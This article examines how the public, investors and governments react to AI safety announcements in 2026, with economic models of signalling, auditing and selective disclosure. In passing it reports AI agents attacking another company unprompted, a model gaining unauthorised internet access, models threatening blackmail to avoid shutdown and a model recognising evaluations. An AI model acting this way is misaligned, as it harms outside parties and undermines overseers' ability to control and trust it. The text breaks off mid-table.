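# How the public and investors respond to AI safety announcements

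## What is a safety announcement, and who reacts to it?

A safety announcement is a public statement by an AI company about the risks of its systems or what it does to reduce them. It may be a set of rules, a table of test results, an essay by the chief executive or a notice that training has stopped. Most people who hear such a statement cannot check it. Some think the company is being candid, while others suspect a sales pitch or a bid for favourable laws. One announcement in September 2026 drew responses from rivals, politicians, the public and the stock market within about a week.

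### The call to slow down in September 2026

On Saturday 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He argued that companies must slow the rate at which they make AI models more capable, for two reasons. First, AI systems had begun to help build their successors, a process known as recursive self-improvement, and he thought this had drastically sped up progress since about the summer. Second, during a cybersecurity test at OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that act on their own over many steps) had attacked another AI company, Hugging Face, without being told to. Amodei feared that in 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

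People inside the companies had been saying similar things for weeks. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement signed in July by 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing automated AI research, but it did not ask for a pause. Three days before Amodei's essay, the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon announced his resignation and accused Anthropic and OpenAI, where he had worked before, of gambling with people's lives.

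Amodei's plan has three parts:

- Each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators lasting access, much like an employee's, so that they can check whether it follows its own safety practices and can report incidents.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress. For some of this they would need government help, possibly including antitrust waivers, as the Associated Press reported in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Says AI Industry Needs to Slow Down* (2026).
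- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, China above all.

Anthropic committed only to the evaluators and did not promise to slow its own training. Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". The Indian Express explained in *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* that he thinks US companies should not slow down by themselves while Chinese laboratories are free to advance. The Argentine outlet Infobae wrote in *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) that Anthropic is acting alone only in letting others examine it, and that any real slowdown depends on someone else.

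The essay appeared at 10 a.m. Eastern time, and the heads of three other AI companies endorsed it the same day, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). About an hour after publication, Elon Musk, who heads SpaceXAI, wrote "Dario is right". Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed at 12:30 p.m., and at 7 p.m. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the direction correct but said the details needed work. Their statements differed a good deal in content. Musk made no commitment, while Altman promised that OpenAI would give independent evaluators the same kind of access. Hassabis connected the essay with his company's earlier proposal for an industry standards body, according to Yeni Şafak's *Top AI leaders back Amodei's call to slow frontier development*.

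In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that ended on 20 September, more than half of Americans said slowing AI development would be a good thing (*Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*, The Straits Times). AI shares fell on 14 September (*Talk of AI pause slams Nvidia, AMD and Intel*, Los Angeles Times). Some commentators saw self-interest. The analyst Gil Luria, for example, thought Anthropic and OpenAI had grown large enough to want regulation that would keep competitors out.

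The evaluator commitment led to access for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. On 15 October Anthropic said that six METR employees had company hardware, office space and access to internal systems, CNA reported in *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They could not access customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. Anthropic said it could not veto METR's findings but could require narrow redactions, which METR may dispute in public. Earlier that week Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish. In November Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which outlines legislation that includes embedded evaluators and "speed limits" on self-improvement. He still considered stopping or pausing AI development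 neither feasible nor desirable.

### Six kinds of announcement

General assurances are hard to test. After Coxon's warning, an Anthropic spokesperson told the Guardian that the company builds models with "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry", a statement that also appears in Formosa Deportiva's *We must slow the pace*. The statement includes no measure, threshold or date that could be used to show it is false. Microsoft's assurance was somewhat easier to test. On 14 September it published a code of conduct meant to ensure that its models "will never resist human interruption, correction, or shutdown", and one well-documented refusal to shut down would count against that.

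A safety policy is a company's published set of rules on which tests a model must pass and which safeguards must be in place before further training or release. Anthropic calls its policy the Responsible Scaling Policy. In the third version, the company dropped an earlier promise to pause dangerous development on its own and added a commitment to publish roadmaps and risk reports. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead". PC Gamer took a hostile view in an article headlined *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Because a company can rewrite its own policy, a reader has to judge both the rules and how likely the company is to keep them under commercial pressure.

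A company usually publishes test results in a system card, a document released with a model that also reports its abilities and known faults. The card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, an earlier Anthropic model, included good results on tests of the model's behaviour and a reason to discount them. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* reports that about 13 per cent of the time the model called out the testers or refused to answer in a way that showed it had recognised a test. Anthropic wrote that it could not rule out that this awareness partly explained the model's low rates of deception.

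Warnings are stranger, because the company is describing the dangers of the kind of product it sells. Amodei wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay published in January 2026, that humanity was about to receive almost unimaginable power and that it was deeply unclear whether its institutions were mature enough to hold it. The Associated Press noted in September that critics had dismissed earlier warnings like this as hype, and Amodei acknowledges the accusation.

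Some safety announcements report actions, such as pausing training or withholding a release. Altman said that the Hugging Face breach had forced OpenAI to pause model training (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). OpenAI had resumed training by mid-September. Amodei has cited Anthropic's delay of its model Mythos as evidence of the company's seriousness. Outsiders can see that a product has not been released, but they mostly have to take the company's word for a training pause because it happens inside data centres.

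When a company admits a failure, it usually offers an explanation, and people often dispute that explanation. OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into another company. Amodei conceded in the September essay that similar, less severe incidents had happened at Anthropic. But Anthropic had also told Congress in a letter that incidents in which Claude hacked outsiders were best understood as a result of misconfiguration, not as evidence of misaligned goals. It later walked the letter back, according to a list of charges by the advocate Nathan Calvin that the blogger thezvi reproduces in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*.

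One text can combine several of these kinds of announcement. The September essay contains a warning about botnets, an admission about incidents, a new commitment on evaluators and a general assurance that Anthropic has tried to put caution ahead of speed. Any measure of the reaction to the essay therefore includes the reactions to all four.

### The audiences and what they can check

Members of the public can check almost nothing in a safety announcement, and most hear about it through news reports, which may differ from what the company published. Amodei was careful to distinguish pacing from halting, but the Los Angeles Times headline two days later used the word "pause". The companies' own pages can be hard to interpret for a different reason. De, Lima and Zou (2026), in *What is Safety?*, analysed 75 safety documents from three makers of AI chatbots and concluded that the companies spread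 responsibility across themselves, users and governments while leaving accountability unclear. The study used critical discourse analysis, an interpretive reading of how language builds authority, so it provides evidence about the documents but does not measure how readers respond to them.

Customers know more, within limits. Before buying a chatbot service, a bank can test whether the chatbot leaks account details, but not whether the developer would stop a dangerous training run. The bank also never sees models that the developer uses only in-house.

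Advocates and journalists can read the long documents and compare versions over time, which is how they notice when a company drops a promise. But they still depend on what the company discloses. Amodei conceded that although Anthropic's model cards and risk reports run to hundreds of pages, "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, seized on this as an admission that a long report can still be incomplete.

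Journalists can also leave out the conditions under which a result holds. Anthropic researchers gave AI models the emails of a fictional user who planned to shut them down and was having an affair, and some models threatened blackmail. As Transformer pointed out in *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?*, most coverage failed to stress that the researchers had repeatedly tried to provoke blackmail. David Sacks, then President Trump's AI adviser, used the study to argue that anyone can steer a model into producing a result that makes headlines.

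Investors have revenue figures and, once a company prepares to sell shares to the public, a prospectus filed with the securities regulator. thezvi noted that Anthropic had filed one by late October. Investors have a narrower concern than the public does. They want to know whether a slowdown would cost money, and who would lose it. Joel Brookhart, an analyst at SemiAnalysis, told the Los Angeles Times that he expected no material slowdown.

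Governments can check the most because they can compel disclosure, and some run their own tests. The UK AI Security Institute, for example, was among the outside bodies that evaluated Claude Sonnet 4.5. Governments are also the audience with the power to punish companies. Berkowitz suggests that the chief executives may have publicly embraced safety because they saw no other way to avoid a crackdown on someone else's terms, while US legislators were begging the Speaker of the House to keep it in session over AI. Sacks, by then out of office, dared the companies to slow down without waiting for government. If they did not, he wrote, everyone would know that the call was a bid for regulatory capture, meaning rules shaped to suit the companies they regulate.

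### How researchers measure a reaction

Opinion polls record what a sample of people say at one time. Pollsters can track change by repeating a question, but they cannot tell what caused it. Reuters/Ipsos has asked since March whether AI is having a negative effect on society, and the share who said yes rose from 36 per cent in August to 39 per cent in September. Coxon's resignation and Amodei's essay both came between the two polls, but so did many other events. The rise may also be due to chance. With 1,277 respondents, the margin of error for a figure near 39 per cent is about 2.7 points either way (at 95 per cent confidence, for a simple random sample), and for the change between two polls of that size it is about 3.8 points.

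Survey experiments directly test whether an announcement changes people's opinions. A researcher randomly assigns people to read different texts, such as Amodei's essay with or without the evaluator commitment, and then asks both groups how much they trust Anthropic. Because the assignment is random, a difference in the average answers larger than chance would produce is an effect of the commitment. But the setting is artificial. In daily life, nobody makes people read the essay, rivals and critics respond to it within hours, and an effect measured a minute after reading may fade by the next week. Researchers have run far more of these experiments on companies' social and environmental claims than on AI safety, so much of the experimental evidence has to be extrapolated from those studies.

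Behaviour is useful evidence because people give something up when they buy or cancel a subscription, take a job or resign. In his November essay, Amodei claims that companies almost always become more interested in a responsible practice when recruits who turned them down say they chose Anthropic because of it. His claim deserves some discount because he is a chief executive recalling events in support of his own strategy. Anthropic's revenue passed $11.5 billion in the second quarter of 2026, but sales are also hard to interpret, because people buy from companies they distrust when the product is good enough.

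For share prices, economists use an event study, a method that estimates how much of a price change is due to a particular piece of news. They first work out from past data how a share usually moves with the market, and then compute the abnormal return:

abnormal return = R − (a + b × M)

Here R is the share's actual return on the day, M is the market's return, a is the share's usual return when the market is flat, and b is how much the share usually moves for each 1 per cent move in the market. If a is zero, b is 1.5 and the market falls by 1 per cent, the expected return is −1.5 per cent. A share that falls by 3 per cent that day therefore has an abnormal return of −1.5 per cent.

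The calculation removes the market's general movement, but it cannot separate the effects of news that arrives together, and several pieces of news came out over the September weekend. SoftBank, which owns part of OpenAI, fell 11 per cent on the Monday, but Altman had also just said that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public in 2026, which is bad news for a shareholder regardless of safety. Anthropic and OpenAI had no publicly traded shares, so investors could react to the call only by trading shares in suppliers, part-owners and listed rivals. If chipmakers lose value because investors expect fewer chip orders, those investors have taken the talk of a slowdown seriously, so a fall in share prices is not a sign of disbelief.

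### What "trust" refers to

Reports on public opinion tend to use "trust" for at least four attitudes. Trust in AI is an expectation about the technology, for instance that it will do more good than harm. Trust in a company is a willingness to rely on it when one cannot check what it does, because it seems competent and well-meaning. Belief in a single claim is narrower. A person might accept that Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, because METR would protest if Anthropic could, and trust Anthropic on nothing else. A fourth is approval of a policy, such as a slowdown, which need not involve the companies at all.

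A person can hold one of these attitudes without another. Coxon believed the warnings about AI and resigned because he did not trust the companies issuing them. Many ordinary respondents may hold a milder version of his view. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, a majority welcomed a slowdown, and a larger majority worried that AI companies had not gone far enough to prevent serious harm. In *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), CBS News reported that people in a CBS News/YouGov survey wanted to slow AI without stopping it and tended to doubt that companies would manage it responsibly by themselves. Support for what Amodei asked for is therefore weak evidence of trust in him, and it could well come from distrust.

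Most of the autumn polls asked about the technology, policy or AI companies as a group. The AP-NORC Center asked about the pace of development (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). To learn whether the September essay changed trust in Anthropic, a pollster would have had to ask about Anthropic by name before and after 12 September, and compare people who had heard of the call with people who had not. By 20 September about seven in ten Americans said they had followed news of the call, and the rest probably differed from them in other ways too.

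## Does it matter what a safety claim costs the company and who checks it?

An AI company that announces good safety results knows more about its models than its audience does, and it gains if the audience believes it. Economists have studied situations like this since the 1970s, mostly with job applicants and polluting firms in mind. Their theories explain why people may reasonably ignore a true statement. They also suggest ways to make it believable, such as an act that would be too expensive for a careless company to copy, or a check by someone the company does not control.

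### Cheap talk

Economists call a statement cheap talk when it costs nothing to make and nobody can check it. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models how much such talk can convey. A sender who knows a fact sends a message about it to a receiver, who then chooses an action that affects them both. If the two want different actions, the sender divides the range of possibilities into intervals and reveals only which one contains the truth. The closer their interests, the more the receiver can learn.

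Suppose the risk of a new AI model lies somewhere between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The public wants scrutiny equal to the risk, and the company wants 0.1 less. If the public believed exact figures, a company with a risk of 0.6 would report 0.5, and the public would soon stop believing them. At most two messages would remain credible, "lower risk" for anything under 0.7 and "high risk" for anything above. The public would respond to the first with scrutiny of 0.35 and to the second with 0.85. A company whose risk is exactly 0.7 wants scrutiny of 0.6, which is equally far from both, so it gains nothing by lying. If the company instead wanted 0.25 less scrutiny than the public did, it would say "lower risk" whatever the truth, and the public would ignore it.

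People can distrust an AI company's assurances just because they think the company wants less scrutiny than they do, even if they don't think its staff are unusually dishonest.

Many safety announcements, however, are not pure cheap talk. Navin Kartik's *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* distinguishes cheap-talk models from models in which a speaker can withhold facts but cannot falsify them. A system card is closer to the second kind, because a company that invented test results would risk exposure by its own staff, while leaving out an awkward result is much safer.

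### Acts that a careless company would not copy

In *Job Market Signaling*, Spence (1973) asked how an employer can tell good workers from poor ones before hiring them, when every applicant has a reason to claim to be good. In his example, one group of workers produces 1 and the other produces 2. Education does not change what anyone produces, but it is harder for the less productive group, so each unit of education costs them 1 and costs the others one half.

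Suppose the employer pays 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units of education and 1 to everyone else. A less productive worker who gets the education is left with 2 − 1.5 = 0.5, so he is better off skipping it and earning 1. A more productive worker is left with 2 − 0.75 = 1.25, so he gets the education. The employer is therefore right that educated workers are more productive, although education taught them nothing useful. Any requirement between 1 and 2 units separates the two groups in this way. If the employer required only 0.8 units, both groups would get the education and the employer couldn't use it to tell them apart.

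Under Spence's condition, a safety signal is informative only if it costs a careful company less than a careless one. A national advertising campaign about AI safety is expensive, but it fails this condition because a careless company could run it for no more money.

Spence was describing people who enter a market rarely, and he noted that more prominent participants can rely on a reputation for reliable signals instead. Anthropic and OpenAI make announcements every few weeks, so their record of keeping promises should count for a good deal. Spence also observed that an attribute can be a signal for one kind of job but not another. Similarly, a company that stops training so it can repair its security has given some evidence that it takes security seriously, but less evidence about what it would do if a rival were about to overtake it.

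### How far should an observer's opinion move?

Bayes' rule is the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of new evidence. Suppose an observer gives a company a 30 per cent chance of being careful. After seeing what the company does, the observer's belief should be:

chance that the company is careful = (0.3 × p) / (0.3 × p + 0.7 × q)

Here p is the share of careful companies that would do the same, and q is the share of careless ones. If 90 per cent of careful companies and 80 per cent of careless ones claim to take safety seriously, the result is 0.27 / (0.27 + 0.56), or about 33 per cent. The table compares this with two other cases. All the shares are invented for illustration.

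| What the company does | Careful companies that do it | Careless companies that do it | Belief, starting from 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims to take safety seriously | 90% | 80% | 33% |
| Takes a costly act | 60% | 10% | 72% |
| Boasts about its safety | 50% | 80% | 21% |

The boast lowers the observer's opinion of the company because the observer thinks careless companies boast more. If that is right, distrusting a boast is a sound inference rather than cynicism.

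Whether belief rises or falls depends only on which of the two shares is larger, not on the starting opinion. An admirer who began at 70 per cent would also lower their estimate after the boast, to about 59 per cent. So when two people react to the same announcement in opposite ways, they probably disagree about what sort of company makes such announcements, and more facts about the announcement itself may not resolve that disagreement.

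A company can also lose some of the credit for a costly act by boasting. If the boast and the act are independent pieces of evidence, a company that does both ends up at about 62 per cent, and one that takes the costly act without advertising it would do better.

Nobody has measured these shares for AI companies. There are few frontier companies, and no agreed list of which ones are careful. The arithmetic is useful mainly as a reminder to consider how often a careless company would have done the same thing.

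### OpenAI's pauses and the model it shelved

OpenAI's conduct in the late summer of 2026 is a good test because the company reported steps that seemed to involve some sacrifice. On 7 August it said it would slow the development and release of its Astra model until it had the right safeguards. Its safety policy, the preparedness framework, required this, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). On 18 August OpenAI disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error to earn a reward. The pause covered its latest models intended for deployment. Fortune (2026) reported that smaller training runs and evaluations continued while the largest planned run stayed on hold. OpenAI restarted a large run on 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026).

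Another pause followed in September, after a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models, and resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began (The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*). In late September, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope.

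*OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that OpenAI lost training time in the August pause, delayed Astra somewhat and moved resources towards safety. It is hard to put a price on this because outsiders had no date from which to measure the delay. Axios noted that the timing of Astra's release had been unclear even before the pause. The September pause was a few days shorter but probably more disruptive per day, because staff could not use the best models for their own work. By shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI gave up whatever the model would have earned, though that may have been a modest amount, since the company had only just released Astra itself.

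Outsiders could confirm little except that GPT-6.1 Astra was not on sale. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had told the administration it planned to delay Astra, but this does not confirm that any training stopped. On 22 October two outside evaluators, METR and Redwood Research, said that they had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review earlier in the year. OpenAI told them it had since patched every vulnerability that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

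The pauses also served OpenAI's own interests. The company needed to repair its systems to protect itself after its agents broke into another company. It was also preparing for an expected sale of shares to the public, and several senior safety staff had recently left. Andrew Freedman, who heads the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, considered the pause a legitimate effort but argued that more researchers would have left without it (Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*). The commercial motive is even clearer with GPT-6.1 Astra, because few businesses would want to buy an agent that exceeds its instructions.

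An act can be informative even when its motives are mixed. How informative it is depends on how often a careless company would have done the same, which may be quite often after a public accident. If 80 per cent of careful companies and 50 per cent of careless ones would pause after an accident, a pause raises an observer's belief that the company is careful from 30 to about 41 per cent. That is more than a bare assurance would achieve, but far less than the 72 per cent in the table.

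A company with good containment may never need to pause. Anthropic said in August that if developers followed the safeguards in its 186-page report, they would not have to pause work on its most capable models. If that was true, the company that kept training was the safer of the two. An observer therefore cannot rank Anthropic and OpenAI on safety by which one paused.

Experts differed on how much the pauses meant. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, thought the August pause was a positive sign and a possible guide for the future. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, said that keeping humans in charge "will take more than a unilateral temporary pause" (Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks*). These views are compatible, because Toner was judging whether OpenAI had behaved well and Aguirre was judging whether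 the pause was enough.

OpenAI deserves some credit for keeping a rule it had written for itself, but it was also rewriting that rule at the time. In February, Anthropic had softened its pledge to pause. A commitment constrains a company only weakly if the company can revise it just before keeping it becomes expensive.

### Letting someone else look

Letting an outsider inspect the company comes closer to meeting Spence's condition than a pause does. A careless company has more to hide, so inspection hurts it more. The value of the inspection depends on what the inspector is allowed to see and publish.

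Research on consumer brands suggests that outside ratings affect how people receive a company's claims. In a 2011 experiment, *How Sustainability Ratings Might Deter 'Greenwashing'*, Parguel, Benoît-Moreau and Larceneux showed people a company's statements about its social responsibility with an independent sustainability rating. A poor rating hurt the company's image when it had made such statements, because people concluded that its motives were less sincere. This is consistent with the rating helping people tell honest claims from boasts. It is uncertain whether AI audits have the same effect, because a sustainability score is much easier to understand than an evaluator's report on monitoring systems.

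Polls offer only indirect evidence about AI. In a CBS News/YouGov poll, people tended to doubt that companies would manage AI responsibly by themselves, which suggests that they want outside checks. But people who want an auditor may still not believe its reports.

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) make the fullest case for such checks in *Frontier AI Auditing*. They argue that companies cannot earn well-founded trust just by publishing more, because many of the relevant details are legitimately confidential and take expertise to interpret. They want auditors to see this material and publish conclusions that others can rely on. Several of the authors work for organisations that assess AI models and might gain from more auditing, which is a reason to judge the proposal by its arguments.

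The proposal's four "AI Assurance Levels" describe how much an audit can establish. At the lower levels, the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. At the highest level, the auditor could rule out materially significant deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues place the best existing practice at level 1. They recommend level 2, which involves more access and less reliance on the company's statements, as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers, and they think levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible. When a company says in 2026 that outsiders have reviewed its model, this does not necessarily mean that the reviewers could have detected deception by the company.

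Embedded evaluators are meant to see more of a company's conduct than outside testers do. An outside team that tests a finished model for two weeks sees little of how the company treats its unreleased ones. METR's staff inside Anthropic can notice if the company departs from its rules between releases. Because METR may dispute redactions in public, Anthropic would risk public criticism by making unreasonable ones. The arrangement still depends on Anthropic's consent, and people who work beside a company's employees for months may become reluctant to criticise them.

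The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is a weaker guarantee. President Trump and six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed it on 29 September 2026. It covers internal controls, a board committee and an external auditor. Trump called it morally binding, but it is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court, as NDTV Profit reported. A company that dislikes its auditor's work could end the arrangement without breaking the law. The promise may still have some value, because dismissing an auditor would be public and journalists could ask about it.

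### Do auditors add anything if the company chooses and pays them?

Critics object that an auditor who depends on a company for work will tell the company what it wants to hear. Observers learn less from a pass if the auditor also passes many careless companies. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that a company is careful, and the auditor passes 95 per cent of careful companies. If the auditor passes only 10 per cent of careless ones, a pass raises the observer's estimate to about 80 per cent. If it passes half of the careless ones, the estimate rises to 45 per cent, and if it passes 90 per cent of them, the estimate rises only to 31 per cent.

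The best evidence on this comes from pollution control. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) reported a two-year field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants chose and paid the firms that audited their emissions. These auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were typically higher. For a randomly selected group of plants, the researchers instead assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others repeat some of the measurements. Those auditors reported more truthfully, and their plants then polluted less.

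That result strongly supports the objection to letting companies choose and pay their own auditors. It also shows that the problem can be fixed. But an AI audit is harder to repeat than a chimney reading, so paying auditors from a central fund and assigning them at random might achieve less without agreed tests.

To limit conflicts of interest, Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors disclose their financial relationships and that standard contract terms stop companies from shopping for a friendly auditor. People who move between AI companies and auditing firms would have to wait before starting the new job. They also recommend a body that checks auditors and can withdraw their accreditation, and call for urgent work on other ways to pay for audits. They write that companies now usually grant access through individually negotiated contracts whose terms the public seldom sees. According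 to them, companies can also substantially influence what outsiders examine and publish.

A reviewer who depends on a company's permission can still find problems. METR and Redwood needed OpenAI's cooperation for their review, yet they published weaknesses and disclosed that they had not verified the repairs. This bad news makes their report more believable, because a reviewer under the company's control would have been unlikely to include it. A report that finds no problems deserves much less weight if the company selected the reviewer and keeps the terms private.

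### Why the threat of an audit can make a company say less

Outside scrutiny also changes what companies publish, and more scrutiny does not always lead to more disclosure. Lyon and Maxwell (2011), in *Greenwash*, studied this with a model of environmental reporting. They define greenwash as publishing good news while withholding bad news, so that the company looks better than it is. In one of their examples, a US government programme let electric utilities report only their successful projects. The participants reported cuts in greenhouse gases between 1995 and 2003 while their emissions rose. Marquis and Toffel (2012), in *When Do Firms Greenwash?*, call the practice selective disclosure and note that it makes companies seem transparent.

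In Lyon and Maxwell's model, a firm has two activities, and each may turn out well or badly for the environment. The manager may or may not learn how each one turned out. He can publish what he knows or keep quiet, but he cannot lie. If he reports a success without accounting for both activities, an activist may investigate. An activist who finds a hidden failure punishes the firm for hiding it, but not for the failure itself.

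The interesting case is a manager who knows of one success and one failure. He can publish both, publish only the success, or say nothing. His choice depends on how the expected penalty compares with the most he could gain from hiding the failure:

η = (α × P) / (u − d)

Here α is the chance that the activist catches and punishes the firm, P is the penalty, and u and d are what a success and a failure are worth to the firm. The manager always publishes the success alone if η is 0 and never does if η is 1 or more.

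When firms give up greenwashing, some become open and others go silent. A firm that everyone expects to do badly publishes both its successes and its failures, because a success improves its image a lot and a failure surprises nobody. A firm that everyone expects to do well publishes neither, because a success would improve its image only a little, a failure would damage it a lot, and silence carries no penalty.

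When the penalty is high, a firm stays silent if r is above 1 / (2 − θ) and publishes everything if r is below it, where r is the probability that an activity turns out well and θ is the probability that the manager knows the outcome. If the manager of a firm with r = 0.8 has a 50 per cent chance of knowing each outcome, the threshold is 0.67 and the firm stays silent. If he has a 90 per cent chance, the threshold rises to 0.91 and the firm publishes everything. The threshold rises because the public can excuse silence from a manager who may not know the facts, but takes it for concealment when he almost certainly knows them.

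For AI companies, this means that critics who attack every incomplete report may push a well-regarded company to publish less. The risk is greatest if the company can plausibly claim that it has not tested for a particular problem. As a remedy, Lyon and Maxwell suggest encouraging firms to adopt internal systems that track their environmental impact. In their model, a firm has no reason to install such a system on its own, because it could then no longer claim ignorance. By the same reasoning, rules that require AI companies to run particular tests would make criticism of incomplete reports more likely to produce openness. However, the model is simplified, because its activist follows a fixed rule and it leaves out that real companies can sometimes lie.

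There is some evidence that scrutiny can increase disclosure across an industry. After the Exxon Valdez oil spill in 1989, major oil companies on average doubled the space they gave to environmental matters in their annual reports, according to research that Lyon and Maxwell cite. Exxon had to describe the accident, but its competitors did too. Something similar may have happened in 2026, when Anthropic and Meta reported escapes or break-ins by their own models around the time of the Hugging Face incident.

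### What silence can mean

The table uses invented figures to show how differently an observer can interpret silence. If 90 per cent of careful companies and 80 per cent of careless ones claim to take safety seriously, the probability that a company making no such claim is careful falls from 30 to about 18 per cent. If careless companies make the claim more often than careful ones, that probability rises instead to about 52 per cent.

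Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) found in *Unmitigated?* that 32 per cent of the world's 100 largest listed companies acknowledged no AI risk in the public documents examined. For the 1,000 largest, they estimate 62 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 54 to 70. They examined 539 documents from 200 companies and recorded whether each company acknowledged any of 24 risks from AI. Language models did the first sorting, and people reviewed the results.

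A company may say nothing about a risk because it has not thought about it, or because it manages the risk well and sees no benefit in saying so. Saeri and colleagues conclude that outsiders cannot tell these companies apart. They add that a company that discloses gets little credit and may attract criticism, much as one would expect from Lyon and Maxwell's model.

The researchers compared the documents with the judgements of 272 experts and found no correlation between how severe the experts thought a risk was and how many companies mentioned it, so silence about a risk did not mean that experts considered it minor. None of the 100 largest companies acknowledged the risk that competition leads developers to neglect safety. Among the 13 in that group that develop general-purpose AI, 11 mentioned discrimination and only two mentioned misalignment, meaning AI systems that act against human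 goals. Of the 100 largest, 71 reported some measure to reduce AI risks and 68 acknowledged a risk, so at least three reported a measure without acknowledging any of the risks.

The sample did not include OpenAI or Anthropic because they had no publicly traded shares. The researchers collected most of the documents in January and February 2026, months before the attack on Hugging Face, and companies may have become more forthcoming since. Saeri and colleagues recommend that all large companies report on a common set of risks, with additions for their industry and their role in developing or using AI. If a company then failed to mention a listed risk, the omission would be easier to interpret because the company would have been asked about it.

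## What does research on corporate social responsibility communication show?

Models of signalling and disclosure predict how a sensible audience would react when a company praises itself, while marketing researchers have measured how people actually react. Most of their studies concern what companies say about their social and environmental conduct, known as corporate social responsibility (CSR) communication. In a typical experiment, researchers introduce a real or invented company, show randomly chosen groups different accounts of its good deeds, and ask everyone to rate the company. The classic experiments did not involve AI companies, so applying their results to Anthropic or OpenAI takes some extrapolation.

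### Admitting a business motive

A company's good deed usually benefits the company too. *When Is Honesty the Best Policy?* (Forehand and Grier, 2003) tested whether it helps to admit this. The study varied how obvious the benefit to the firm was and what motive the firm gave, then had 160 students at a university on the US West Coast rate the firm. They rated it lowest when its benefit was obvious and it claimed to act purely for the public. MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Perception of Deception* reported that students felt deceived only when they heard about the altruistic goals without the profit-seeking ones. Coppock (2003) concluded that a company that gains from its good deeds may do best to say so openly.

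The penalty was largest among students who thought about the reasons for the firm's behaviour before they rated it. If AI audiences are similar, they will respond worst to a company that claims to act purely out of public spirit when critics are already discussing what it stands to gain. Critics were doing so in September 2026, when David Sacks raised the suspicion of regulatory capture.

Forehand and Grier showed that admitting a business motive can keep people from liking a company less, but not that it makes them like the company more than if it had kept quiet. Students rated the company only once, so the study gives little evidence of how long the effect lasts.

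The experiment treats motives as either public-spirited or self-serving. Ellen, Webb and Mohr (2006), in *Building Corporate Associations*, found that consumers make finer distinctions. Their subject was motive attribution, the audience's judgement of why a company did or said something, and they identified four kinds:

- Values-driven: the company helps because it thinks helping is right.
- Strategic: helping also serves ordinary business goals, such as winning customers.
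- Stakeholder-driven: the company gave in to pressure from employees, customers or others.
- Egoistic: the company is exploiting the cause.

Many consumers saw several of these motives at once. They responded best when they thought the company's motives were values-driven and strategic, and badly when they thought the motives were stakeholder-driven or egoistic. So people accepted that a company wanted to make money, but gave it little credit for doing good under pressure. Skarmeas and Leonidou (2013), in *When Consumers Doubt, Watch Out!*, likewise found that people doubted a company's commitment more when they saw egoistic or stakeholder-driven motives, and less when they saw values-driven ones. Researchers can only measure the motives that people perceive, so part of the pattern may arise because people attribute better motives to companies they already like.

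A reader who agrees with Andrew Freedman that more researchers would have left without OpenAI's August pause will see it as a response to pressure from staff. Another reader may think that OpenAI paused because businesses will not buy agents that break into other companies. Going by Ellen, Webb and Mohr's findings, the commercial explanation should harm OpenAI less than the explanation about staff, even though neither credits the company with much concern for the public.

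### Companies with bad reputations

*The Effect of Corporate Social Responsibility Activities on Companies With Bad Reputations* (Yoon, Gürhan-Canli and Schwarz, 2006) reports three experiments with undergraduates. In the first, 128 students read about Zenet, an invented Belgian cigarette maker. Some also read that Zenet supported cancer charities, and others that it supported environmental charities. The source was either Zenet's own advertising or an independent nonprofit that rates companies. A control group read nothing about charitable support.

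In the second experiment, 124 students read about Exxon, and the independent source was a newspaper article. The environment was the cause related to Exxon's oil business, and cancer was the unrelated cause. The table shows the average ratings of the two companies, from 1 (extremely bad) to 7 (extremely good).

| What the students read | Zenet (tobacco) | Exxon (oil) |
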